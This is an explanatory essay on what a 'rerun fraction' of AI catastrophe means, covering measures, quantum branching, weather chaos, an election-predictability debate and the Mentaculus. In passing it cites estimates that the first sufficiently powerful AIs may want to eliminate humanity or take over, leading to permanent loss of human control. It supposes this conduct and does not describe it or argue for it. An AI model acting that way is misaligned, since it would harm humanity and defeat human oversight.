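# What must be held fixed when rerunning history from the present to ask how often AI catastrophe follows

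## What a rerun of history is and what has to be specified

One way to explain a probability of AI catastrophe is to say that "in 20% of reruns from today, AI causes a catastrophe". Researchers, company heads and journalists quote such probabilities as "p(doom)", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described lawmakers, investors and the general public reacting to figures of 10%, 20% and more. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so people sometimes imagine restarting history from the present many times, under the same laws of nature, and working out the share of runs that end in catastrophe.

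Suppose that Ana and Ben both accept the sentence, and both take "today" to be December 2026. Ana is thinking of the world exactly as it is, down to the last particle. She believes that humans go extinct before 2050 in a fifth of its futures, which differ only because of quantum chance. Ben is thinking of every world that would look like ours to a careful reader of the news. He believes that in a fifth of them people permanently lose control of AI systems at some point, perhaps centuries from now and perhaps without anyone dying. Ben could consistently believe that the fraction Ana has in mind is close to zero. They agree on the number but are making different claims, and they would notice only if one asked the other what differs between the reruns.

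### The rerun fraction

A rerun is one imagined course of history from a stated starting point, under the actual laws of nature. An ensemble is the whole set of reruns that someone considers, together with the weight that each receives. The rerun fraction, F, is the weighted share of the ensemble in which the stated outcome occurs by the stated deadline. If the laws are deterministic, so that a complete state of the world at one time allows only one future, then

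F = μ(starting states in M that lead to the outcome) / μ(M)

A microstate is the complete physical state of the world at a time, down to every particle or the full quantum state. Nobody could write one down, so people describe the present by a macrostate, a coarse description that very many microstates fit. A macrostate might specify, for example, which governments, companies and AI models exist and how many chips there are. M is the set of all microstates at the start date that fit the description, and the grain of the description is how much detail it contains.

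The symbol μ stands for a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each region of M. We can't calculate F by counting microstates, because in classical physics a particle can be at infinitely many positions. M therefore normally contains infinitely many microstates, infinitely many of them may lead to the outcome, and the ratio of two infinities is undefined. A measure replaces the count with something like volume. The usual choice in classical physics is volume in the space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of all the particles. Choosing a different measure can change F.

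The words "lead to" refer implicitly to the laws, under which each starting state develops into a history. The outcome is a yes-or-no test on that history up to the deadline, so whoever defines it must decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a world where a few thousand people survive in bunkers.

If the laws involve chance, a starting state no longer settles whether the outcome occurs. Each state s in M then contributes a probability p(s), the chance that a history beginning at s reaches the outcome by the deadline, and the fraction is the average of those chances over M:

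F = (1/μ(M)) ∫ p(s) dμ(s), with the integral taken over M

The deterministic formula is the special case in which every p(s) is 0 or 1. Very different ensembles can have the same F. For example, F is 20% if p(s) is 1 on a fifth of M and 0 on the rest, and also if p(s) is 0.2 everywhere. It is also 20% if p(s) is 0.5 on a quarter of M and 0.1 on the rest (0.125 + 0.075). Better measurement of the present could in principle reveal the outcome in the first case, but not in the second.

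### What a specification has to state

F has a value only once each item below is specified. One of them concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

| Item | What the speaker has to settle | Two settings that can give different fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | The moment at which the reruns begin | December 2026; January 2020 |
| Grain | How much detail all the starting states share | Every particle; whatever a well-informed newspaper reader knows |
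| Measure | How much each region of M counts | Equal weight for equal volumes; extra weight for states that some person finds more plausible |
| Facts that stay the same | Which facts do not vary between reruns | One difficulty of alignment throughout; a difficulty that varies |
| Later events | What must happen after the start for a rerun to count | Nothing; no nuclear war |
| Outcome | Which histories count as catastrophe | Human extinction; permanent loss of control |
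| Deadline | The date by which the outcome must occur | 2050; none |

The table omits the laws of nature because a rerun by definition uses the actual ones, although physicists and philosophers still dispute what those are. Choosing the grain is a form of the reference class problem, which arises because a single case belongs to many classes and an outcome's frequency differs between them.

People often don't say what they assume about later events, or say it only in small print. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a long series of dates and probabilities for advanced AI. A footnote restricts the dates to futures with no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Anyone restating those dates in terms of reruns would have to discard every rerun that contains such a catastrophe or pause.

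### Outcome and deadline

For any fixed choice of the other items, moving the deadline later or widening the definition of the outcome can never lower F, because every history that counted before still counts. How much F rises is an empirical question, and the increase can be large.

The estimates that Axios collected are easy to misread as directly comparable. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's higher figure does not imply that he is more pessimistic, because it covers a wider range of outcomes and, as quoted, has no time limit. He could still put the chance of extinction within ten years far below Hubinger's figure.

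Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, made the same complaint three years earlier in *My views on "doom"* (2023). People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and he replied that the question has many versions with different answers. He separated dying from having a bad future, and thought there was a good chance of bad futures without extinction, for instance ones in which AI systems take over.

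*My AI Opinions* has numbers that allow a rough calculation of the gap. The post gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass a certain threshold will want to eliminate humanity, where the threshold is the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, the post adds a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, through partly misaligned AIs, an abhorrent regime, or a war or engineered plague on the way. If we treat the 30% as conditional, and wanting to eliminate humanity as doing so, the chance of the wider outcome is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%. Someone with these beliefs could therefore report 20% or 44%, depending on which outcome they counted as catastrophe.

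Whether delay lowers F also depends on the deadline. *My AI Opinions* observes that an international pause might postpone the danger for centuries but barely change p(doom), the chance of eventual catastrophe. With a deadline of 2050, the same pause could reduce F almost to zero.

Survey evidence on deadlines is harder to interpret. In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered a recurring survey run by the research group AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey asked roughly a quarter of them about human extinction or similar disempowerment within a hundred years, and asked the others one of two close variants. It also asked everyone about "extremely bad outcomes". The median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. One of the two variants had no deadline, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a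 median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for it among 1,321 people.

AI Impacts safely concludes that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance for all time. Concluding that the deadline hardly matters would be much less safe, because AI Impacts assigned the question variants at random, so respondents didn't have to make their answers consistent across variants, and medians that fall on round numbers hide small differences.

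*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the no-deadline question, with "unimpeded" added in parentheses. That one word adds a condition on what happens later. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Most of the gap may come from who chose to attend, but the paper also lists the added word among the possible causes.

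### Why reruns differ

If one rerun ends in catastrophe and another does not, either they began in different microstates within M, or they began in the same one and diverged because the laws involve chance. People are also unsure about many facts that are the same in every rerun. That uncertainty adds to the spread of opinions about F, but not to the variation between reruns.

Differences between starting microstates can matter even when they are too small to notice, because many physical systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart at a rate roughly proportional to the distance already between them. A gap that doubled every day would grow a trillionfold in forty days. Chaos is compatible with determinism because each exact state still has a single future. But states that no instrument could tell apart have different futures, so one macrostate can contain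 starting points for both good and bad histories.

Reruns that differ in their details can still agree about the outcome. Next year's storms would fall on different days in nearly every rerun, but winter would be colder than summer in all of them. AI catastrophe might depend on details, as the date of a storm does, or it might happen in almost all reruns or almost none. A point of no return is a time after which almost every rerun ends the same way. The threshold in *My AI Opinions* is slightly different, because it concerns what an AI could do if it wanted to. Reruns that start just after that threshold could still end differently if the description of the starting point doesn't specify what the AIs want.

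Quantum mechanics is the usual candidate for chance in the laws of physics. On the textbook reading, a measurement makes the quantum state collapse at random to one of the possible results, and the starting state fixes only the probabilities. The many-worlds reading, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett, has no collapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), every possible result of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own world. A world here means all macroscopic objects in a definite, classically described state, and each world has one past and many futures.

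Everett branches are these effectively separate histories. The theory writes the quantum state of the universe as a sum of terms, one for each world i, each multiplied by a number αᵢ called its amplitude. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude |αᵢ|², and the weights of all the worlds add up to 1. Suppose standard quantum mechanics predicts that an experiment will give result A with probability 1/3 and result B with probability 2/3. Both worlds come about, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Counting the two worlds as equals would wrongly give each result a probability of 1/2. Worlds are also hard to count because their boundaries are only approximate and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no exact moment at which one splits.

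Many-worlds is deterministic, because the quantum state of the whole universe at one time fixes it at all times, but the formula for F under chancy laws still applies. A rerun is a single course of history, which here means a single branch, and one starting state can lead to both safe and catastrophic branches, so its contribution can lie between 0 and 1. For a starting state s, that contribution, p(s), is the total weight of the catastrophic branches that descend from s, divided by the total weight of all branches that descend from s. For practical purposes, this equals the probability on the collapse reading. It does not settle whether branch weight should be called a probability. The encyclopedia treats the link as a postulate and describes a long dispute over attempts to derive it.

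An unknown constant is a fact that we do not know but that is the same in every rerun. The difficulty of alignment may be one. If no effort that people could plausibly make this century would solve alignment, that is true in every rerun, and someone who gives this even odds is unsure whether F is high or low. Speaking loosely of "worlds" makes this easy to miss. In the LessWrong thread *what to read on the informal multi world model*, someone asks about the forum's habit of speaking of worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. A commenter objects that these worlds are possibilities in a speaker's mind, whereas Everett branches are physical, and that AI might kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present. "Every branch" is probably too strong, since quantum mechanics gives some minute amplitude to nearly any course of events. But the objection holds if it is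 restated as almost all branches by weight, because being able to imagine a world where alignment is easy does not mean that any appreciable share of our futures contains one.

A rerun fraction is thus supposed to be a feature of the world, whereas a credence is a person's degree of belief given their evidence. Once the specification is complete, the laws determine F, regardless of what anyone thinks. This is only a supposition, because nobody can rerun history to check, and a coarse macrostate may have no uniquely correct measure. Two people with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences about AI catastrophe, but they cannot both be right if they assign different values to the same F. The percentages from Hubinger, Amodei and the surveyed researchers are all credences. Each of these people could also spread their credence over several values of F, and their credence in catastrophe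 need not equal F.

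## Restarting from the exact physical state

In the earlier example, Ana holds the exact state of every particle fixed, so her description of the present fits only one microstate. A microstate is a single point with no volume, so the formula for F would divide zero by zero. The obvious fix is to give that microstate all the weight, which makes F equal to p(s) for that state.

If the laws of physics are deterministic, a million reruns would all produce the same history, so F would be exactly 0 or 1. Ana could still be 20% confident that humans go extinct before 2050, but she would then be 20% confident that F is 1. Her claim that extinction happens in a fifth of reruns would be false. Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic world can contain other kinds of objective chance, but these would not make exact reruns differ.

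Quantum mechanics supports Ana's claim only under some interpretations. Pilot-wave theory (Bohmian mechanics) is deterministic. It adds a definite position for every particle to the quantum state, so reruns that restore both the state and the positions always end the same way. Under the collapse interpretation F is a probability, and under many-worlds it is a share of branch weight, either of which can take any value from 0 to 1.

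### Weighing branches instead of counting them

The Born rule sets the probability of a measurement result equal to its squared amplitude. The philosopher Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, notes that collapse theories more or less stipulate this rule as part of their laws. Many-worlds has no such stipulation, because every result occurs. Someone might therefore ignore the squared amplitudes and define F as the fraction of branches with a catastrophe.

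Khawaja recounts an objection to counting branches from the philosopher David Wallace. Suppose you measure a particle whose spin can come out up or down. This produces two branches, so counting gives each result a share of 1/2. In the "up" branch only, you then measure a second particle. Now the first result was "up" in two of three branches, so its share has risen to 2/3 although nothing has happened to the first particle. With weights, the second measurement divides the weight of the "up" branch between its two successors, so the total weight of "up" stays the same.

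A count could therefore give almost any answer about AI catastrophe. Suppose a single quantum event decides whether catastrophe happens, with a weight of 0.2 on catastrophe and 0.8 on safety. In the safe branch, physicists later make ten measurements with two possible results each, which split it into 1,024 branches. If the catastrophic branch has not split, counting branches gives an F below 0.1%, while weighting them gives 20%. Real branches split all the time, whether or not anyone makes a measurement, and their number also depends on how finely we choose to divide them.

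Khawaja thinks that counting survives these objections if a person counts the branches that exist when they observe the result. If you look straight after the first measurement, you should give "up" a credence of 1/2. If you keep your eyes shut until after the second measurement, you should give it 2/3, even though the branching is the same. Even if this rule is right for credences, it can't define F, because F is not supposed to depend on when anyone looks, and after extinction nobody will be there to look. Khawaja also presents the conflict with the Born rule as a problem for many-worlds. Experimental frequencies agree with squared amplitudes, so anyone who accepts Khawaja's argument has a reason to doubt many-worlds, but not to calculate F by counting.

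### How fast quantum differences grow

Even if F can lie between 0 and 1, it could still be very close to one of them. Perhaps 99.9999% of the weight descending from the present leads to the same outcome. Whether it does depends on how quickly differences between individual particles lead to differences between events that people care about.

The physicists Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated the speed for colliding balls. Quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so there is always a small uncertainty Δb in how far off-centre two balls will meet. Because the balls are round, a collision magnifies this uncertainty by a factor of about 1 + 2l/r, where r is a ball's radius and l is the distance it travels between collisions. After n collisions, where

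n = −log(Δb/r) / log(1 + 2l/r),

the uncertainty is as large as a ball, and it is open which ball gets hit next. The table applies the formula to four systems, with growth factors that follow from the radii and distances that Albrecht and Phillips assumed.

| System | Smallest possible Δb | Growth per collision | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air molecules | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m | about 4,250 times | fewer than 1 |
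| Water molecules at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 4.6 times | fewer than 1 |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 times | 25 |

This calculation assumes that the bumper cars have no drivers. Real drivers steer, which shrinks many small disturbances. The estimate for air and water is harder to dispute, because nothing there corrects a molecule's path.

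Albrecht and Phillips also argue that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. Their main example is a tossed coin. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which they trace to the jostling of molecules in the fluid around nerve cells, and they calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn. They offer this only as a plausibility argument, and their spin rate looks too high. Their formula implies that the coin turns more than 600 times a second, whereas a coin in an ordinary toss turns a few tens of times a second. With a realistic spin, the uncertainty from timing falls to a few hundredths of a turn. That would change the outcome of some tosses but not most, unless the quantum differences had longer to grow before the toss.

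Albrecht and Phillips also discuss a proposed counterexample, a bet on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can change. They reply that the chance in such a bet comes from how someone picks which digit to bet on. F doesn't depend on whether they are right about all probabilities. For F, it matters only that quantum differences reach human affairs by some route, and the best-studied route is the weather.

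### Weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates are slightly longer. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that cutting the error in current starting data tenfold would extend skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. "Perfect twin" experiments are small-scale reruns in which researchers run one model twice from almost identical states. With models detailed enough to represent convection, the difference between the two runs levelled off at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

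Better instruments would not extend these limits indefinitely, because smaller errors grow faster. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. According to research summarised in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), tiny differences grow first through convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms. Waves then carry them outwards, and they eventually alter large pressure systems. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two physics-based models the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. A difference the size of a quantum fluctuation therefore takes only a little longer to change the weather than one a good instrument could detect.

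Research with machine-learned weather models has reopened the question of whether weather can be forecast more than two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, and used the weather that followed each start time to find the starting conditions that would have made its forecasts most accurate. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of these cases, which they optimised over a longer window, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns beat the ordinary ones for 33 days and stayed useful by the standard criterion for 27.5 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, in which case the two-week limit is wrong.

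The evidence for that suggestion is weaker than the 33 days might imply. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting conditions to a different network, Pangu-Weather, error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They conclude that part of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast also works on a grid of one degree, roughly 100 km, too coarse to represent thunderstorms.

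Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain why such a network would miss the butterfly effect even if the atmosphere has it. They trained twelve identical networks on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks that saw all the variables at short intervals forecast much worse, but their errors grew very fast, roughly as they do in the true system. The official versions of Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version was skilful for 2.0 days and small disturbances grew much faster in it. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, slow error growth in these networks reflects what their makers left out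 of the training data, and is poor evidence about the atmosphere.

Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that generate many possible forecasts from one starting point. Differences spread to larger scales in all four, but the rapid early growth at small scales was missing. Their sample is small, covering five days from a single start date, and three of the models began with so much small-scale variation that it had little room to grow. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with learned components.

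This dispute makes little difference to reruns that last several years. GraphCast is chaotic too, and when Vonich and Hakim ran it from pairs of nearly identical states, the gap between them doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, the gap grows a trillionfold in about forty days. So reruns from December 2026 would have different weather by January if the traditional view is right, and probably by spring if it is not.

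### Births, accidents and illness

Different weather changes the details of nearly everyone's day, such as when they leave home, which road they take or whether they go out at all. Conception is extremely sensitive to such changes, because well over a hundred million sperm are typically present and a slight difference in timing or movement lets another one reach the egg. Within months of the start, almost every newly conceived child would be genetically different between reruns. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that the chance of Hitler, Stalin and Mao all being born male was one in eight.

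This route is slow, however. A child conceived in January 2027 turns 18 in late 2045, so the new generation could hardly affect elections or AI companies before the last few years of a 2050 deadline. Accidents and illness can matter sooner, because they can remove adults from power or leave them in place. A fatal crash can depend on a second's difference in timing, and a cancer can begin with a mutation in one cell.

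None of this shows that the large-scale course of events would change. Small differences can change the date of a storm without changing the seasons, and politics or AI development might be more like the seasons. People have debated this in detail about one political event.

### Whether the 2028 election is already settled

In 2024 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how predictable the 2028 US presidential election was. They imagined an observer who knows everything about the present except how future quantum events will turn out. Habryka thought this observer could name the winner with more than 99.9% confidence, but Kwa thought the observer could not.

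Kwa's argument starts with radioactive decays, which shift nearby particles by a few nanometres. He assumed that disturbances to the weather double every four days or so. Even at that slow rate, a disturbance grows from a nanometre to a thousand kilometres in fifty doublings, or about 200 days. After that, natural disasters, pandemics, gaffes, assassinations and deaths from cancer could all differ. In 2024, nobody knew who the candidates would be.

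He added a numerical example. Suppose that the best human forecast of the winning margin is centred on a tie with a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes, and that 90% of the variance is predictable in principle. The random part then has a standard deviation of 24 votes (76 × √0.1), and the predictable part 72. If predictable factors give one party a lead of 72 votes, random events must move the margin by three of their standard deviations to reverse it. The chance of that is 0.13% for a normal distribution, barely above the threshold. But the predictable lead might be much smaller. Averaged over all the leads these assumptions allow, the chance that random events change the winner is about 10%.

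Habryka could still be right under the same assumptions. They imply a probability of about 30% that the predictable lead is more than 74 votes, in which case the observer could be 99.9% sure. The question was about one particular election, and a commenter objected that the 2028 election might not be close.

Habryka's main reply was that some large-scale patterns must survive in a system as big and complicated as the world, and that an omniscient observer would notice all of them. Human forecasters see only the obvious ones, such as polls and economic trends. This is a good objection to any argument that infers quantum uncertainty directly from our own uncertainty. Forecasters' errors measure how much they don't know, and perhaps nearly all of what they don't know is already fixed. But Habryka did not identify any of the hidden patterns, so the reply shows only that the 10% in Kwa's illustration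 could be far too high.

#### Rain in Florida

Another participant tried to find a specific mechanism. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. In Okaloosa County, he received 52,186 votes to Al Gore's 16,989, a lead of 35,197. Gomez, Hansford and Krause had found in 2007 that an inch of rain above normal lowers turnout by about 0.9%. Two extra inches over the county would therefore have lowered turnout by about 1.8% and reduced Bush's lead there by 634 votes, enough to make Gore president.

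The calculation assumes that rain keeps both parties' supporters at home in equal proportion. If rain deters Democrats more, as the title of Gomez, Hansford and Krause's *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain* suggests, Bush would have lost less of his lead. On the other hand, the paper's 0.9% refers to the share of voting-age residents who vote. If it means percentage points, it implies a larger fall in votes than the calculation used.

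Such a storm was possible but rare. The participant found one day with that much rain among 140 early-November days over ten years at a nearby weather station. The 2000 election was also, to his knowledge, the closest of the 59 held up to then. Multiplying 1/59 by 1/140 gives about 0.01%, a tenth of what Kwa needed. The participant still concluded that election-day weather alone puts the figure well above 0.1%, because storms on other tracks would also have changed the result in 2000 and bad weather around the Great Lakes might have changed the result in 1976. Those additions may well be enough to raise the figure that far, but he didn't calculate them.

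#### Settled voters

One objection was that voters, unlike molecules in a gas, resist small disturbances. If someone nudges a plank on a building site, the builders still put it where the plan says. Similarly, a voter's loyalties rest on many connections in the brain, and people tend to interpret even contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. The objector compared this to radiation-hardened chips, which keep three copies of each circuit and use the majority output, so that a single error has no effect.

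The few votes that did change at random would also largely cancel out. A commenter calculated that with a hundred million voters, independent random choices would shift the national margin by about 10,000 votes, or 0.01% of the total. The margin in 2020 was about 4.5%, hundreds of times larger.

I find this convincing against the idea that quantum noise in individual brains decides elections. But it doesn't address events that push many voters the same way, such as a hurricane that damages one region and not another, or the death of a candidate, which affects everybody. Commenters cited a death rate of around 2% a year for people aged 65 to 75, or 8% over four years, though a serious candidate is probably healthier than average. If one in eighty of those deaths depended on quantum events, that alone would give a 0.1% chance of losing a given candidate.

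The participants argued over the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. One thought the wind might have saved him by deflecting the bullet. Habryka answered that wind direction is often predictable and that it was unclear how even a successful attempt would have affected the 2028 election. Habryka's side had the better argument here, because losing a candidate might not change which party wins. Tracing one path from an event to a result is not enough to show that the event matters, since the same result might have come about by another path.

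Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, sided with Kwa because 0.1% is a low threshold. He put the chance that the election is close enough for accidents to decide it at 10% or more, and the chance that fresh quantum events would then change the winner at 1% or more. Multiplying these gives at least 0.1%, and his own guess was between 1% and 10%. One commenter added that people can create quantum uncertainty on purpose. A donor could stake $1 million at odds of a thousand to one, using a quantum random number generator to choose the bet, and give any winnings to a candidate. If $1 billion were certain to turn an even race into a victory, this donor would add 0.05% to the chance that quantum events change the winner.

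Kwa's answer seems more likely to be right, because several routes each come near the threshold and only a very predictable election would rule them all out. It is much less clear how far the true figure is above 0.1%. All these estimates start from 2024, but reruns starting in December 2026 would have less than two years to diverge before the vote.

### AI catastrophe from an exact start

If the deadline is only days away, F for an exact start will usually be very close to 0 or 1. The people, machines and plans that could bring about a catastrophe by Friday already exist on Monday, and the weather has hardly begun to diverge. But language models usually generate text using random numbers, and computers often seed these from physical noise in their hardware, so within seconds the same AI system might produce different outputs in two reruns. This could move F away from 0 or 1 in the rare cases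 where a disaster depended on a single output.

With a deadline years away, the fraction of reruns that end in catastrophe could fall between zero and one. By 2030, reruns could differ in who has died, who won an election and which accidents frightened governments. It is hard to say whether AI catastrophe is more or less sensitive to such differences than an election is. Competition keeps American elections fairly close, because each party adjusts its message to win back voters, and no similar force keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe near one half. But chance influences on individual voters tend to cancel out across a hundred million people, whereas a handful of executives and officials may make the decisive choices about AI, so one person's illness or change of mind could matter much more.

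Ana also needs a much stronger claim than Kwa did. If Kwa is right about the election and AI catastrophe is equally open, that shows only that F is between 0.1% and 99.9%. For F to be 20%, quantum events after December 2026 must be able to turn a probably safe future into one where humans die out, and must do so in a fifth of all futures by weight. Someone who thinks the outcome depends mostly on facts already in place could agree with Kwa about the election and still expect F to be under 1% or over 99%.

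## Restarting from a coarse description of the world

In the earlier example, Ben holds fixed only what a careful reader of the news would know. Some of the microstates that fit his description may lead to a catastrophe and others may not, so F can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even if the laws are deterministic.

A simple arithmetic rule shows how this works. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. The outcome counts as a catastrophe if the number is below 0.2 after an agreed number of steps. Restarting from the exact number gives the same outcome every time. Now suppose the description only places the number within a range one thousandth wide, and all values in that range count equally. After two steps the range is only four thousandths wide, so nearly always either all of its values are below 0.2 or none are, and F is 0 or 1. After ten steps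 the range is 1.024 wide, enough to cover every value between 0 and 1, and F is between 19.5% and 21.9% wherever the number began. After twenty steps F is 20.0%.

Ismael (2009) explains in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* that a region of microstates with a positive volume typically contains infinitely many histories, which lead in different directions. Even a description that fixed every particle inside an AI company's buildings would leave a whole region of possible worlds, because everything outside the buildings would remain open. The laws determine which histories are possible, but we need a measure to determine how much each one counts.

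Philosophers disagree about whether such a fraction can count as a chance. Christian List and Marcus Pivato argue in *Emergent Chance* (2015) that it can, because chance belongs to a level of description. Suppose, for example, that we follow the doubling rule but record only whether the number is in the lower or upper half at each step. If all starting numbers count equally, the record behaves exactly like a series of fair coin tosses, and even a complete record of the past doesn't help predict the next entry. So the probability of one half doesn't come from ignorance of any fact at the level of halves. Rosenthal, in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces* (2012), takes the more traditional view that in a deterministic world only one outcome is objectively possible on a given occasion, so any probability other than zero or one reflects what somebody doesn't know. The two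 sides could agree on the value of F for Ben's description but disagree about whether F is the chance of catastrophe or only a good guide for people who know no more than Ben does.

### The Mentaculus

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer have a proposal that would supply weights for any description of the world. They call it the Mentaculus, after a film character's probability map of the universe.

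Albert argues for it in *Physics and Chance*, starting with a rock that drifts through empty space. Newton's laws allow the rock to throw off one of its particles at enormous speed and veer away, and a few of the microstates that look like a drifting rock lead to that. Nobody expects this to happen, and to explain why, physicists need a weighting that gives those microstates almost no weight. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs found that ordinary volume in the space of positions and momenta seems to be the right weighting. By volume, nearly all the microstates of a half-melted block of ice in a warm room lead to a block that has melted further.

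The same calculation run backwards wrongly implies that the ice was also more melted ten minutes ago. Albert and Loewer avoid this by assuming that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy, which they call the Past Hypothesis. A macrostate has lower entropy when a smaller volume of microstates fits it, so a low-entropy beginning is a comparatively tiny region. The full method for calculating a probability then has five steps.

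1. Take the macrostate in which the universe began, as cosmology will eventually describe it.
2. Give equal weight to equal volumes of microstates within it, and no weight to any others.
3. Let every microstate develop under the laws of motion until the date of interest.
4. Discard the histories that do not match the stated coarse facts about the world on that date.
5. Find the share of the remaining weight that belongs to histories in which the event occurs.

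Albert applies the recipe to an example about births that the philosopher Philip Kitcher had used to argue that physics cannot explain everything. Early in the eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that boys had outnumbered girls among London's newborns in each of 82 years. Kitcher argued that tracing the physics of every conception would not show this pattern to be more than a coincidence. Albert follows the weights to the end of 1623, keeps only histories that contain our galaxy, the Earth, human beings, cities and so on, and asks how much of the remaining weight lies on histories with 82 such years in a row. He expects such a run to be likely, because natural selection holds the ratio of the sexes near a stable value and a long departure from it would be a gigantic coincidence.

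If we replace 1623 with December 2026 and births with catastrophe, the recipe gives a value of F. Loewer similarly claimed in a 2020 paper that the Mentaculus specifies the probability that Donald Trump will be impeached, given the current macrostate of the universe. Hemmo and Shenker quote this claim in *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?* Loewer did not suggest that anyone could calculate the probability. *Mentaculus Laws and Metaphysics* (Demarest 2019) points out that the calculation is far too complicated for anyone ever to perform, since it would have to follow infinitely many possible universes particle by particle.

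The recipe also determines μ. Under Newton's laws, a region of microstates changes shape as it develops but keeps its volume (Liouville's theorem), so microstates weighted equally at the beginning are still weighted equally in December 2026. So μ is volume within M, except that microstates whose pasts violate the Past Hypothesis get zero weight. Without the Past Hypothesis, our records would be misleading in most of the microstates that fit them. In most of M, for instance, a file of safety results for an AI model would exist although nobody had ever run the tests.

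Albert's evidence for the recipe comes from small physical systems. The weighting that accounts for melting ice also gives the right statistics for how air molecules jostle specks of dust and which way pencils fall when balanced on their points. These successes depend on different features of the weighting, so they confirm it largely independently. Albert concedes that comparably strong arguments would be much harder to find for matters such as human evolution, and the case for elections or AI is weaker still. The behavior of dust and pencils is good evidence for how to weight arrangements of molecules, but it provides very little evidence about how much of M contains a cautious laboratory head and how much contains a reckless one, which Albert's theory also determines by volume.

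### Objections to the Mentaculus

Hemmo and Shenker deny that there is a fact about which weighting is correct. On their view, only the actual microstate and its history exist, and the other microstates in M are imaginary. Physicists observe how often one macrostate has followed another, then choose a measure that reproduces those frequencies. Usually more than one measure does, and any of them is acceptable. A measure chosen this way can't explain the frequencies, because it was chosen to match them.

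If that is right, we might never learn from experience which measure to use for F. AI catastrophe has never happened, and measures that agree about every frequency observed so far could still disagree about how often it follows.

Albert and Loewer take the laws to be whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with information. They count the uniform measure among the laws because it takes one line to state and makes the summary vastly more informative. This gives them a reason to prefer it to more complicated measures that fit the same frequencies. Hemmo and Shenker reply that their own system is simpler, since it derives what is true in the measure and the Past Hypothesis from the laws of motion and what we observe. But their derivation includes the step at which a physicist may pick any measure that fits the observed frequencies, and only Albert and Loewer's account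 gives a single value for an event without precedent.

Hemmo and Shenker also object to the macrostates. Every microstate has infinitely many features, and the probabilities depend on which feature we use to group microstates. They see nothing in the laws of motion that favours temperature and pressure over other features, and think we notice those two only because of how our bodies and brains work. This objection barely affects F as applied to December 2026, because the speaker chooses the description and F is allowed to depend on it.

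The objection is more serious for the beginning of the universe, where the Mentaculus needs one particular macrostate. Wallace (2023), in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, shows why with a toy universe in which particles that attract one another start out spread almost evenly through a box. Any slight unevenness on a large enough scale grows until the particles gather in clumps. How uneven a typical start is depends on how finely the description divides the box, so different descriptions of "evenly spread" imply that clumps appear at different times. For this toy universe, Wallace solves the problem by dropping macrostates and directly specifying a probability distribution for the position and momentum of each particle.

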